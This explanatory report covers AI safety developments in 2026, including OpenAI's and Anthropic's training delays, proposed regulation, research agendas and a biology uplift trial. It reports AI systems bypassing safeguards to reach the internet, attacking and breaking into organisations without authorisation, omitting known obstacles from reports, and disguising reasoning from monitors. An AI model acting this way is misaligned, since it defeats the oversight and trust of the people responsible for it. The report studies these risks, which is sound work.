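Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between tests and real use. That should help with later versions of a product, but a new kind of model has no records of real use until somebody uses it. The developer can assume the gap for the previous model still holds, or collect records from its own staff, which means deploying the model internally before knowing how far to trust the tests.

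### What OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said that the pause had come at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission.

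OpenAI's test findings also pointed the same way. In the same month, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported the company's view that the industry had not solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. A company can hold that view and keep scaling for some time, because "much longer" is undefined. An incident in which a model has already got onto the internet leaves less room for interpretation and is often persuasive evidence, but it comes after the safeguards have failed.

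On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes this to safety concerns the company's researchers had raised. OpenAI said it needed to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. Of the decisions described here, this one comes closest to the steps set out above, because people who had studied the model raised a problem and the company stopped its release. But it followed a summer in which several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and competitors and officials were watching. It's hard to say whether the same concerns would have stopped a release a year earlier.

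OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because he expects that as models improve, tests will become more misleading and alignment will become harder. These results also don't show how the new model compares with GPT-6.1 Astra, the one OpenAI's researchers had objected to.

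Unlike GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra was released to the public with unfavourable findings on record. OpenAI judged that it could manage them with refusals, monitoring and tighter internal security. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting the results plainly, but doubts that its extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when most needed.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei argues for slowing AI development without stopping it. He thinks a halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. But he says developers now need to move slowly enough to steer the technology.

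In the same essay he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that Anthropic had decided the next generation would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The six weeks were mainly for better protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

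Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes how the company is using the delay. It has set up highly restricted groups of computers for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. It is replacing some outside software with its own and improving the data and practice tasks it uses in training. Before it adopts a significant new training technique, it now examines whether the technique is safe and whether people will still be able to monitor the resulting model. It has also moved staff to safety work, and it says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

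Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The pause is narrower than it sounds. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced lines, Mythos and Fable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dates the latest of these updates to 9 November and describes the pause as a hold on some newer models until the filters that detect misuse improve.

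The next model didn't exist when Anthropic delayed pretraining, so the decision had to rest on what the company knew about earlier models, its own security and the methods it planned to use. Anthropic says it compared these with a standard and found that they fell short, so in a broad sense findings drove the decision. But the passage on the delay gives no result that fell short and no score that the company must reach by January. Outsiders therefore can't check the judgement, and they won't be able to check in January whether Anthropic has met its standard.

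Incidents probably played some part, despite the assurance that none caused this delay. Ball recounts that in September Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down: AI systems across the industry had begun to help build their successors, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In July, according to KTVU, Anthropic had also disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. Such incidents give a company reason to raise its standards even if nothing has gone wrong that month.

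A company that delays can lose ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Some readers doubted that the delay would set Anthropic back. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would use the time for later training it would have done anyway. Another, who took the delay seriously, noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait without falling further behind its main rival.

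Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also states that the company had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in a prospectus filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. This counts against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay for the essay, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, but objects that the company sets the date, the standard and the length of the wait.

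Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the news, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches cautions that the shares were joining a group of stock indexes at the close of trading, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Anthropic may also have wanted praise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the company was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. A delay can therefore benefit a company as well as hurt it, though none of this shows that Anthropic delayed its model for the sake of its share price or reputation.

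### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves with less and less human involvement. Amodei says models can't yet do this alone but may be able to soon.

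At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. WPXI reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate supports some kind of limit, but not a specific number of days for a company to wait.

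The Straits Times reports that Amodei would like a law requiring a 60- to 90-day wait. Anthropic's version is much shorter, though the company may lengthen it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use one model of AI progress to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about 37 days.

The wait could still be useful if it gives people time to test a model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks may be enough for thousands of automated runs, but it is very little time for an uplift study with human participants or for working out why a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. According to Tech Trenches, research on alignment, security and safety is exempt, so Anthropic can use the new model for that work immediately. The company decides which projects are exempt, and Gan notes that outsiders find this distinction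 hard to draw.

### Proposals for shared rules

Both companies now say that such decisions shouldn't depend on one developer's willingness to lose time. Amodei proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks to alignment, monitoring and security before training a frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests. Mathur reports that regulators could then block a release, and even training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The proposal also includes embedded evaluators.

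Amodei wants the companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they comply with the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but is harsher about Anthropic's strategy. Amodei argues that a leading company can pull rivals towards better practices, for instance because job candidates tell those rivals why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz replies that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race, and he considers the safety practices Anthropic is spreading woefully inadequate.

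OpenAI published its own essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might slip beyond human control if nobody could understand it. They also propose requiring developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In practice, a company would need a safety case before moving to a more capable generation, as well as before a release.

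OpenAI suggests using perplexity along with other evaluations to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower figure is better. If a model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and will publish its progress on it, although the figures are commercially sensitive.

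Perplexity is attractive partly because a developer can calculate it from the probabilities a model assigns to a text, without staging a scenario that the model might recognise as a test. To compare models fairly, companies would have to use the same texts and keep them out of their training data. But two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do with tools and time to think. A developer also can't tell from a measure of general ability whether a model will ignore a warning.

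OpenAI would focus the first threshold on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing. It says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra are an example. A strict rule on monitorability could therefore hold back OpenAI's next models. Much would depend on who applied the rule. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's concession that interpreting shared standards will always take some judgement.

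OpenAI also says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival laboratories follow comparable standards. Shared rules would ease that problem, since a company that waited would know that others had to wait too. A regulator with the power to block a training run would still need evidence to decide when to do so. If a model can recognise the regulator's tests as easily as the company's own, the regulator could stop a safe model or let a dangerous one through.

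## What published research agendas ask for

A regulator that can't trust its tests needs researchers to build better ones, and someone has to decide which problems they work on first. A research agenda is a published list of such problems. Its main readers are funders, officials and scientists looking for a topic, and they are not required to follow it.

### Who writes an agenda, and what "consensus" means

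In May 2026 Singapore held a two-day meeting to update the agenda from a similar meeting a year earlier. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and ByteDance, members of the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, academics, and people from non-profit groups. All took part as individuals, so their contributions don't commit their employers to anything.

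The participants worked from a draft. Casper and Mindermann explain that its writers updated the 2025 edition with research proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent attempts to set priorities. They sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and everyone at the meeting, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. This process merges many people's suggestions quickly, but it favours topics from earlier documents. It also ties the agenda closely to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose chair, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the steering committee, so a problem's appearance in both documents doesn't give funders two independent opinions.

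"Consensus" here means only that the writers tried to record points of broad agreement among the contributors. They describe rounds of feedback but no vote, and they concede that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the objectives. The agenda therefore gives a funder good evidence that a listed problem deserves work, but little help in choosing between listed problems. The writers add that they drafted the text in English, that some parts of the world had no contributors, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI.

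Casper and Mindermann mark certain subjects as "areas of mutual interest", on which rivals lose little by cooperating, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. Such subjects are especially useful to identify when competitors are taking part. Filters that remove sexual abuse material or bioweapon protocols from training data are an example, because they are easy to share and no developer gains from having such content in its data.

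### From three areas to four

The 2025 edition covered three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience. Casper and Mindermann say the change was made because a growing number of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that efforts to prevent harm were not enough by themselves.

One open problem in risk assessment is how to estimate the worst a model could do, since tests can't rule out behaviour they fail to provoke. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed how strongly its GPT-4o model flattered people, and the released model affirmed some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Researchers can get a closer estimate by testing a version that hasn't learned to refuse requests, or by making small changes to the weights, but no established method lets them estimate the worst case with confidence.

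When outsiders test a model, the company doesn't want to hand over its weights, and the evaluator doesn't want the company to see the questions in advance. Casper and Mindermann would like arrangements that keep both the weights and the questions secret. They think this is technically possible, but someone still has to build the arrangements and work out how much access each kind of test requires.

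Researchers also need to measure the abilities that would come before a loss of human control, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself to another computer or resist shutdown. Experiments have begun to test these abilities one at a time. Success at one task is early evidence about that ability, but doesn't establish that the system could escape control altogether.

The second area, development, begins with specifying what a system should do. A chatbot rewarded for answers that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. In one line of research, the system treats the user's goal as uncertain and learns about it over time. But people's preferences change, and some are incomplete, so researchers still have to decide what counts as a user's true goal before a system can infer it.

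Another development problem is how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model permanently. According to Casper and Mindermann, even the best "unlearning" methods can be undone with several hundred steps of retraining. In at least one experiment, filtering out text about biological hazards before pretraining made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied later did. Nobody yet knows which other abilities this works for, and experiments on pretraining data are slow and expensive.

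A more distant aim is to put a mathematical upper limit on how often a system will misbehave, as engineers do for jet engines. Present methods can't do this for frontier models. Such limits may be useful sooner for smaller parts, such as code written by an AI or the software that confines it.

Control covers what people do once a system exists. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning. Training the model until the monitor stops raising alarms could teach the model to disguise its reasoning while keeping the bad behaviour. Researchers want to know how to keep that reasoning honest and readable while training continues.

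They also need ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One approach uses weaker but more trusted models to monitor stronger ones, perhaps in several layers, and estimates the chance that the whole arrangement works. However, nobody has verified that the monitoring models are aligned. Another proposal is a guardrail with no goals of its own, which blocks an agent's next action if it estimates that the action would break a safety rule. Casper and Mindermann include oversight research on their own list, but warn that better ways to oversee very capable systems may simply encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They urge readers to be wary of "safetywashing", or work that is presented as safety research but doesn't improve safety.

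Societal resilience includes tracking how far companies have automated their own research. Casper and Mindermann want measures of how research effort divides between people and machines, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps up with automated capability work. Investigators also need ways to find out whose agent committed a fraud and which published model a harmful model in circulation came from. A hidden mark in the weights can help trace a model only if it survives retraining.

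### Priorities by type of harm

For policymakers, Casper and Mindermann also sort the research under seven headings, according to the harm it is meant to reduce.

| Type of harm | Research they put forward |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Harder tests of attack skills; AI tools that help defenders find and patch flaws faster |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Uplift studies, with practical limits on acceptable risk; worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
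| Child safety and image-based abuse | Shared filters for training data; ways to remove "nudification" abilities that survive later changes to a model |
| Mental health | Methods to measure and prevent flattery that reinforces harmful beliefs; fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release |
| Agents in the economy | Defences against hidden instructions; tests of many agents working together |
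| Open-weight models | Tests of deliberate retraining for harm before release; lasting removal of dangerous knowledge |
| Loss of control | Tests that still work when a model recognises them; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |

Repairing vulnerabilities is a major focus of the cyber priorities. According to Casper and Mindermann, new models had abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Finding a flaw helps the software's owner only after someone writes and installs a patch. In the meantime, an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw, so research that speeds up patching could prevent more damage than research that finds more flaws.

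In biology, models have outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks, including one on virology laboratory protocols, but researchers still need uplift studies to tell how much the models would help a novice. Limits on acceptable risk matter just as much. If an uplift study found that a model raised novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, a developer without an agreed limit would still not know whether to release the model.

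Models with published weights make both problems more urgent. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, depending on the ability. A company that discovers a dangerous ability and restricts it with safeguards may therefore have less than a year before people can download a model with a similar ability. DNA screening remains useful after that point because, unlike refusals and account bans, it doesn't depend on which model a person used to plan an order.

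On loss of control, Casper and Mindermann also ask for secure ways to tell authorities about internal deployments that cross a regulatory threshold. Developing these is partly a technical problem, but they will be of no use unless a law or an agreement sets the threshold.

### Where adoption is the obstacle

In the agenda, Casper and Mindermann acknowledge problems besides child safety that more science won't fix. They say the largest barrier to watermarks and other ways of labelling AI-generated content is standardising them and integrating them into applications, although the labels could also be more reliable. They also say that testing what an open-weight model could do after malicious retraining is uncommon in practice, and that market incentives alone hadn't been enough to prevent some incidents that researchers had foreseen for years.

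They turn part of this into a research question about what happens inside an organisation that leaves a known safeguard unused. The question is good but awkward for an agenda that excludes policy research, because a machine-learning experiment can't reveal why a manager shipped a product without a filter. Somebody would have to interview the staff, read the internal records and look at what the company stood to gain.

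The writers also published a companion report on managing the risks of agents, which deals with practice more than discovery. It sets out ten principles:

- for design and development: least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), traceable identity and auditability;
- for testing and deployment: validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability;
- for operation and monitoring: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight.

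Suppose a company has an agent that pays its invoices. Least privilege would keep the agent out of the payroll system, and interruptibility would let an accountant stop it halfway through a batch of payments. Some of the principles already have tools that work across different systems, so a company could adopt them now. Others, especially those for groups of agents and for products assembled from several suppliers' parts, still depend on unfinished research, and a company would be guessing at how to apply them.

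### Problems sorted by what is missing

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) classifies each problem by whether it comes from a lack of scientific consensus, a clash between AI practice and established risk management, or poor implementation of something already agreed. Its 29 authors, led from the University of Oxford, reviewed the literature on each of the usual stages of risk management: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable, and reducing them. For each stage, they listed the unresolved problems and named the people best placed to work on them.

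Under planning and identification, they list 15 problems and attribute only one to a lack of scientific consensus. Eight arise because frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, and six are failures of implementation. Lack of consensus is a bigger obstacle to gathering evidence about a system, whether from internal tests, outside assessments or use after release. It accounts for four of the eight problems there, including how to keep capability tests valid as models improve. A funder of technical research could reasonably start with those four, while a standards body might do more good with the first 15.

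AI companies depart most clearly from established safety practice in how they decide what risk to accept. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which don't account for how likely or how severe harm would be. Ziosi and colleagues also see a problem with assessing only "marginal risk", the risk a new model adds to some baseline. If the baseline is a competitor's latest model, each release can look acceptable while the total risk keeps rising. For example, if every new model carried 5% more risk than the one before, ten releases would raise the risk by 63%.

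Ziosi and colleagues don't rank their problems or propose solutions. They warn that a short list of problems on a subject may be a bad sign, because people have to understand it fairly well before they can say what is unresolved. Their list is not an independent check on the Singapore agenda, because at least five of the list's authors, including Casper, also worked on that agenda.

Companies also publish research agendas, such as Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which Casper and Mindermann draw on for the question of how a model comes to have a particular persona. That question is about the model itself, as are many of the risks that companies have committed to testing for. Ziosi and colleagues find that many frontier developers' safety frameworks, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, concentrate on dangerous abilities and on tendencies such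 as deliberately underperforming in tests. The frameworks give less systematic attention to the tools a model can use, who has access to it and what other software it is connected to. Researchers who took their questions only from companies would therefore miss part of the risk.

### What 53 experts put first

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, tried to rank topics. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had published in those areas, to rate them. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area. About half of those who described their background worked in academia, most of the others worked in industry or non-profit organisations, and one worked mainly for a government.

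Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each area they assessed, using a five-point scale. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million in extra funding over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each statement and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

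| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
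| Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

Most of the top-ranked topics involve evaluation and monitoring, while traditional machine-learning theory ranks near the bottom. One respondent worried that research on the top-ranked topic, forecasting new abilities, might help people build those abilities, which could cancel out the gain in safety.

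Another group of areas scored well on importance but poorly on tractability. Controlling access to models and hardening their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, the widest gap in the survey. Protecting the supply chain of software and hardware scored 4.57 and 3.00. Weight security and preventing a model from copying itself out of the company's computers showed the same pattern. A low tractability score means that $10 million wouldn't go far, which is unsurprising because this work may involve a company's whole computing infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes lasting two to five years for AI-specific cyber and infrastructure security. A small team should probably work on something else, but a government could use these scores to identify areas where only a large funder can help.

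The exact order of the ranking is not very reliable. Only three people rated the importance of the area that came first, and all three gave it the top mark. If one of them had given it a 4, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas from the ranking because too few people had rated them. They say that every area in their top 15 averaged at least 4 on both questions, but two have tractability scores below 4. One of these, the study of how language models reason and where their reasoning fails, also appears in the table of important areas that are hard to make progress on.

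Most areas also had different raters. People chose the subjects they knew, so the three who scored nuclear and biological tests may never have scored cyber tests. A small difference between two areas might reflect stricter raters. Respondents may also have favoured their own fields, which can't be checked because the survey was anonymous. Of the 53 respondents, 52 named at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues find this encouraging, but researchers are likely to think that of at least one subject they have chosen to work on.

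The evidence for a broad preference for evaluation and monitoring is stronger than the evidence for the order in which the areas rank. Sixteen people rated the search for hidden abilities, at least 14 rated evaluation methods, and nine rated agent monitoring. All three areas scored above 4 on both questions. The Singapore agenda and the Oxford list also treat the science of measuring dangerous abilities as unfinished. Self-selection may still explain some of the preference, because people who work on evaluations are the most likely to choose to rate that category.

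The survey and the Singapore agenda differ more on which harms count. The survey defines severe harm by deaths and money, which gives little weight to fake nude images of children, a harm that has its own heading in the agenda. The survey also left out governance and the study of AI's wider social setting. It ended in March 2025, before the agent break-ins of 2026, and acknowledged at publication that newer reasoning models had already raised problems it didn't cover.

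### Ranking by importance, tractability and neglect

Funders often add a third factor, neglect, to the two in the survey. An extra million dollars usually does more in a field that has almost no money than in one that has plenty, because the first researchers to arrive can take the easiest problems. The three factors fit together as follows:

value of an extra dollar = (harm prevented per 1% of the problem solved) × (percentage of the problem solved per 1% more spending) × (percentage increase in spending per extra dollar)

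The terms in brackets stand for importance, tractability and neglect, in that order. Multiplying them makes sense because the percentages cancel, which leaves harm prevented per dollar. The survey's scores from 1 to 5 don't cancel this way, and a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much prevented harm as a score of 2. A funder can therefore use "promise" to rank areas roughly, but not to work out how much better one area is than another.

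In an example with invented topics and figures, a funder has $1 million to spend. One topic is teaching agents to report their own errors honestly, and the other is detecting forged orders to laboratories.

| Invented topic | Harm prevented if fully solved | Current spending | Share solved per 1% more spending | Value of the extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error reports | $10 billion | $50 million | 0.20% | $40 million |
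| Forged orders, cautious estimate | $4 billion | $10 million | 0.09% | $36 million |
| Forged orders, hopeful estimate | $4 billion | $10 million | 0.11% | $44 million |

The extra million raises spending on honest error reports by 2%, which solves 0.4% of a $10 billion problem and prevents $40 million of harm. Forged orders are a smaller problem, but the same million raises spending on them by 10%. On the cautious tractability estimate of 0.09%, this solves 0.9% of the problem and prevents $36 million of harm, so the funder should choose error reports. If the estimate is 0.11%, a difference too small for any expert to defend, the million prevents $44 million of harm and the funder should choose forged orders instead.

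Neglect is easier to estimate, but it can change the ranking just as easily. Suppose the funder uses the hopeful estimate, then learns that companies already spend another $2.5 million on detecting forged orders. The extra million now raises spending by only 8%, its value falls to about $35 million, and error reports rank first again.

A careful funder would treat the two topics as roughly equal and choose between them on other grounds, such as which one has a team ready to start. It might also split the money. Rankings are more useful for separating topics that differ by a factor of ten, which they can do even if every estimate is somewhat wrong.

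The formula also scores each topic separately, although many topics in the Singapore agenda are useful only together. An uplift study and a limit on acceptable risk, for example, are each of little use without the other. A funder who relied on the formula might pay for only the higher-scoring one and get little benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues didn't score neglect. Their tractability question partly captures it, since a respondent who knew a field was already well funded might doubt another $10 million would help. They describe tests for dangerous abilities as underfunded relative to their importance, and 5 of the 31 respondents who favoured such work called a lack of funding for talented people the main bottleneck. Casper and Mindermann likewise call the assessment of AI's effects on society "greatly under-emphasized in current research", without giving a figure. To use the formula, a funder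 would first have to measure how much work each topic already receives.

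## What can be studied only after release

Researchers can do much of the work on these agendas before a model reaches the public. Some of a model's effects appear only later, because they depend on who uses it, for how long, and how employers, schools and other AI systems respond. Researchers can look for these effects mainly through usage records, incident reports, experiments with people, and population statistics.

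### Why earlier tests miss some harms

Professional testers know what to ask a model, and many biology tests use questions that experts wrote in technical language. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave beginners AI help in a real laboratory. They suggest that a beginner may not notice a wrong answer or know which question to ask next. Of the participants with AI, 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyse. A test that gives the model a clear photograph and a precise question therefore measures help that many users never get. Tests can also miss harm to users unlike the testers, such as a lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night.

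Other effects take months to build up. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people with AI began to find it less helpful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. A test lasting one afternoon would have recorded only their first impressions. Harm to a profession can take much longer to appear. A firm that gives its trainees' work to an AI system may notice no loss for years, until its experienced staff retire and nobody has learned to do their work.

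Systems also affect institutions and each other. Suppose job applicants use one model to send out hundreds of letters and employers use another to sort them. Employers could come to distrust applications so much that they go back to hiring people they know, and nobody would discover this by testing either model alone.

### Usage records

Usage records start as conversations with a chatbot or logs of what an agent did. The company removes names and often has a model sort the records into categories. The records then show what people use the system for and how that changes. Hsu and Arnesen used such records to compare OpenAI's models in deployment with the same models in tests.

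The Anthropic Economic Index links conversations with Anthropic's model Claude to a catalogue of the tasks that make up American occupations. It also classifies uses as "automative", where the AI does the task in place of a person, or "augmentative", where the AI helps a person do the task. The index came out in March and September 2025 and in January and April 2026.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, combined these releases with payroll data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew less in occupations where automation made up more of the use. Where automation's share was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower on the March 2025 figures and about 8 points lower on the later ones. The link was weaker for older workers. Augmentative use had no significant link with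 employment growth among the youngest workers and a small positive one from age 41. The similar results from two sets of records make a chance finding less likely, but they can't show whether automation caused the difference.

The records describe tasks rather than workers, so a student who asks Claude to fix a program for a class adds to the figures for programmers. Claude itself decides whether a use counts as automation, so a systematic error in its judgement would affect the figures for every occupation. The March 2025 release covered only the consumer application, while later ones also include requests from other companies' software, so an apparent change in how people work could come from counting different users. The records also leave out people who use other companies' models.

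Heavy use also doesn't prove that a system has much effect. In the laboratory trial, some people hardly used the AI, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens (words or parts of words) with it. Yet Hong and colleagues found no significant link between use and success at growing cells, the task with enough successes to check. A company with only the usage records might have concluded that its heaviest users were learning the most. Outsiders rarely have the records needed to check such a conclusion.

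### Incident reports

An incident report describes something that went wrong, the system involved and the harm, and an official or database editor classifies it. Public databases rely heavily on news stories, while laws in California and New York require large developers to report serious incidents themselves. Researchers can then read the collected cases closely or count them.

One well-described case can prove that a failure is possible. The OpenAI agent that misapplied an instruction and switched off security alerts is an example. Another company could test its own agents for the same mistake if the report included the wording of the instruction, the agent's permissions and how staff noticed the problem. A database entry that said only "AI agent disables alerts" would be of little use for such a test.

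Incident counts are much harder to interpret, because they rarely come with a measure of how much people used the system. If a database listed 200 incidents in one year and 300 in the next while use tripled, listed incidents per use would have halved. But the true number of incidents might have grown faster than the list, because journalists tire of familiar failures. Fraud victims may never learn that a model wrote the message that fooled them, which helps to explain the lack of systematic data on AI-generated scams that Bengio and colleagues describe.

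Even when reporting is mandatory, a company can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models, but a developer that never searched its logs would have had nothing to disclose and would have looked safer. Incident reports are therefore more useful for working out what would have prevented a failure than for ranking companies by safety.

### A biology trial with 153 novices

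Experiments with people can show whether the AI caused a difference, because researchers assign access at random. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The models' safety filters were off, so refusals from those filters could not hide what the models could contribute.

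Over eight weeks, participants attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Their five tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. They worked without protocols or human help and chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

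The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three middle tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, at 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. If AI had no effect, a difference at least that large in the AI group's favour would arise about 6% of the time. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the AI group's lead in this task was significant.

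So few people finished that the researchers also built a statistical model after the fact, pooling the results of all five tasks. It estimates the ratio of people's success rate with AI to their success rate without it, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Success with AI, relative to without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three middle tasks, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Three middle tasks, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
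| A typical new task of this kind, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The claim that AI raised success about 1.4-fold per task comes from the last line. That figure is a prediction for a hypothetical task, and its interval runs from a decrease of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps with such a task. People with AI also got further before they failed, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. That supports some benefit, though this analysis was also done after the trial.

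The trial makes it unlikely that these models more than about tripled a novice's chance of success on a typical task, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and the actual rates were far lower. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

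The result also doesn't cover everyone who might misuse a model. A trained biologist, or a novice with better software built around the model, might gain more from the same AI. Participants couldn't study at home, and they didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figure as an estimate of the worst case.

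### How the models changed before publication

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. It began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and Anthropic's Opus 4. The researchers added GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By the end of the last session, developers had already replaced the models that participants used for most of their work. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months later. By late 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

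The delay was reasonable, because cells take time to grow and the team had to analyse the results and consult experts on whether publication was safe. But someone who cited the trial in late 2026 as evidence about current AI would be describing products more than a year old. The estimate of 1.4 is the part most likely to be out of date.

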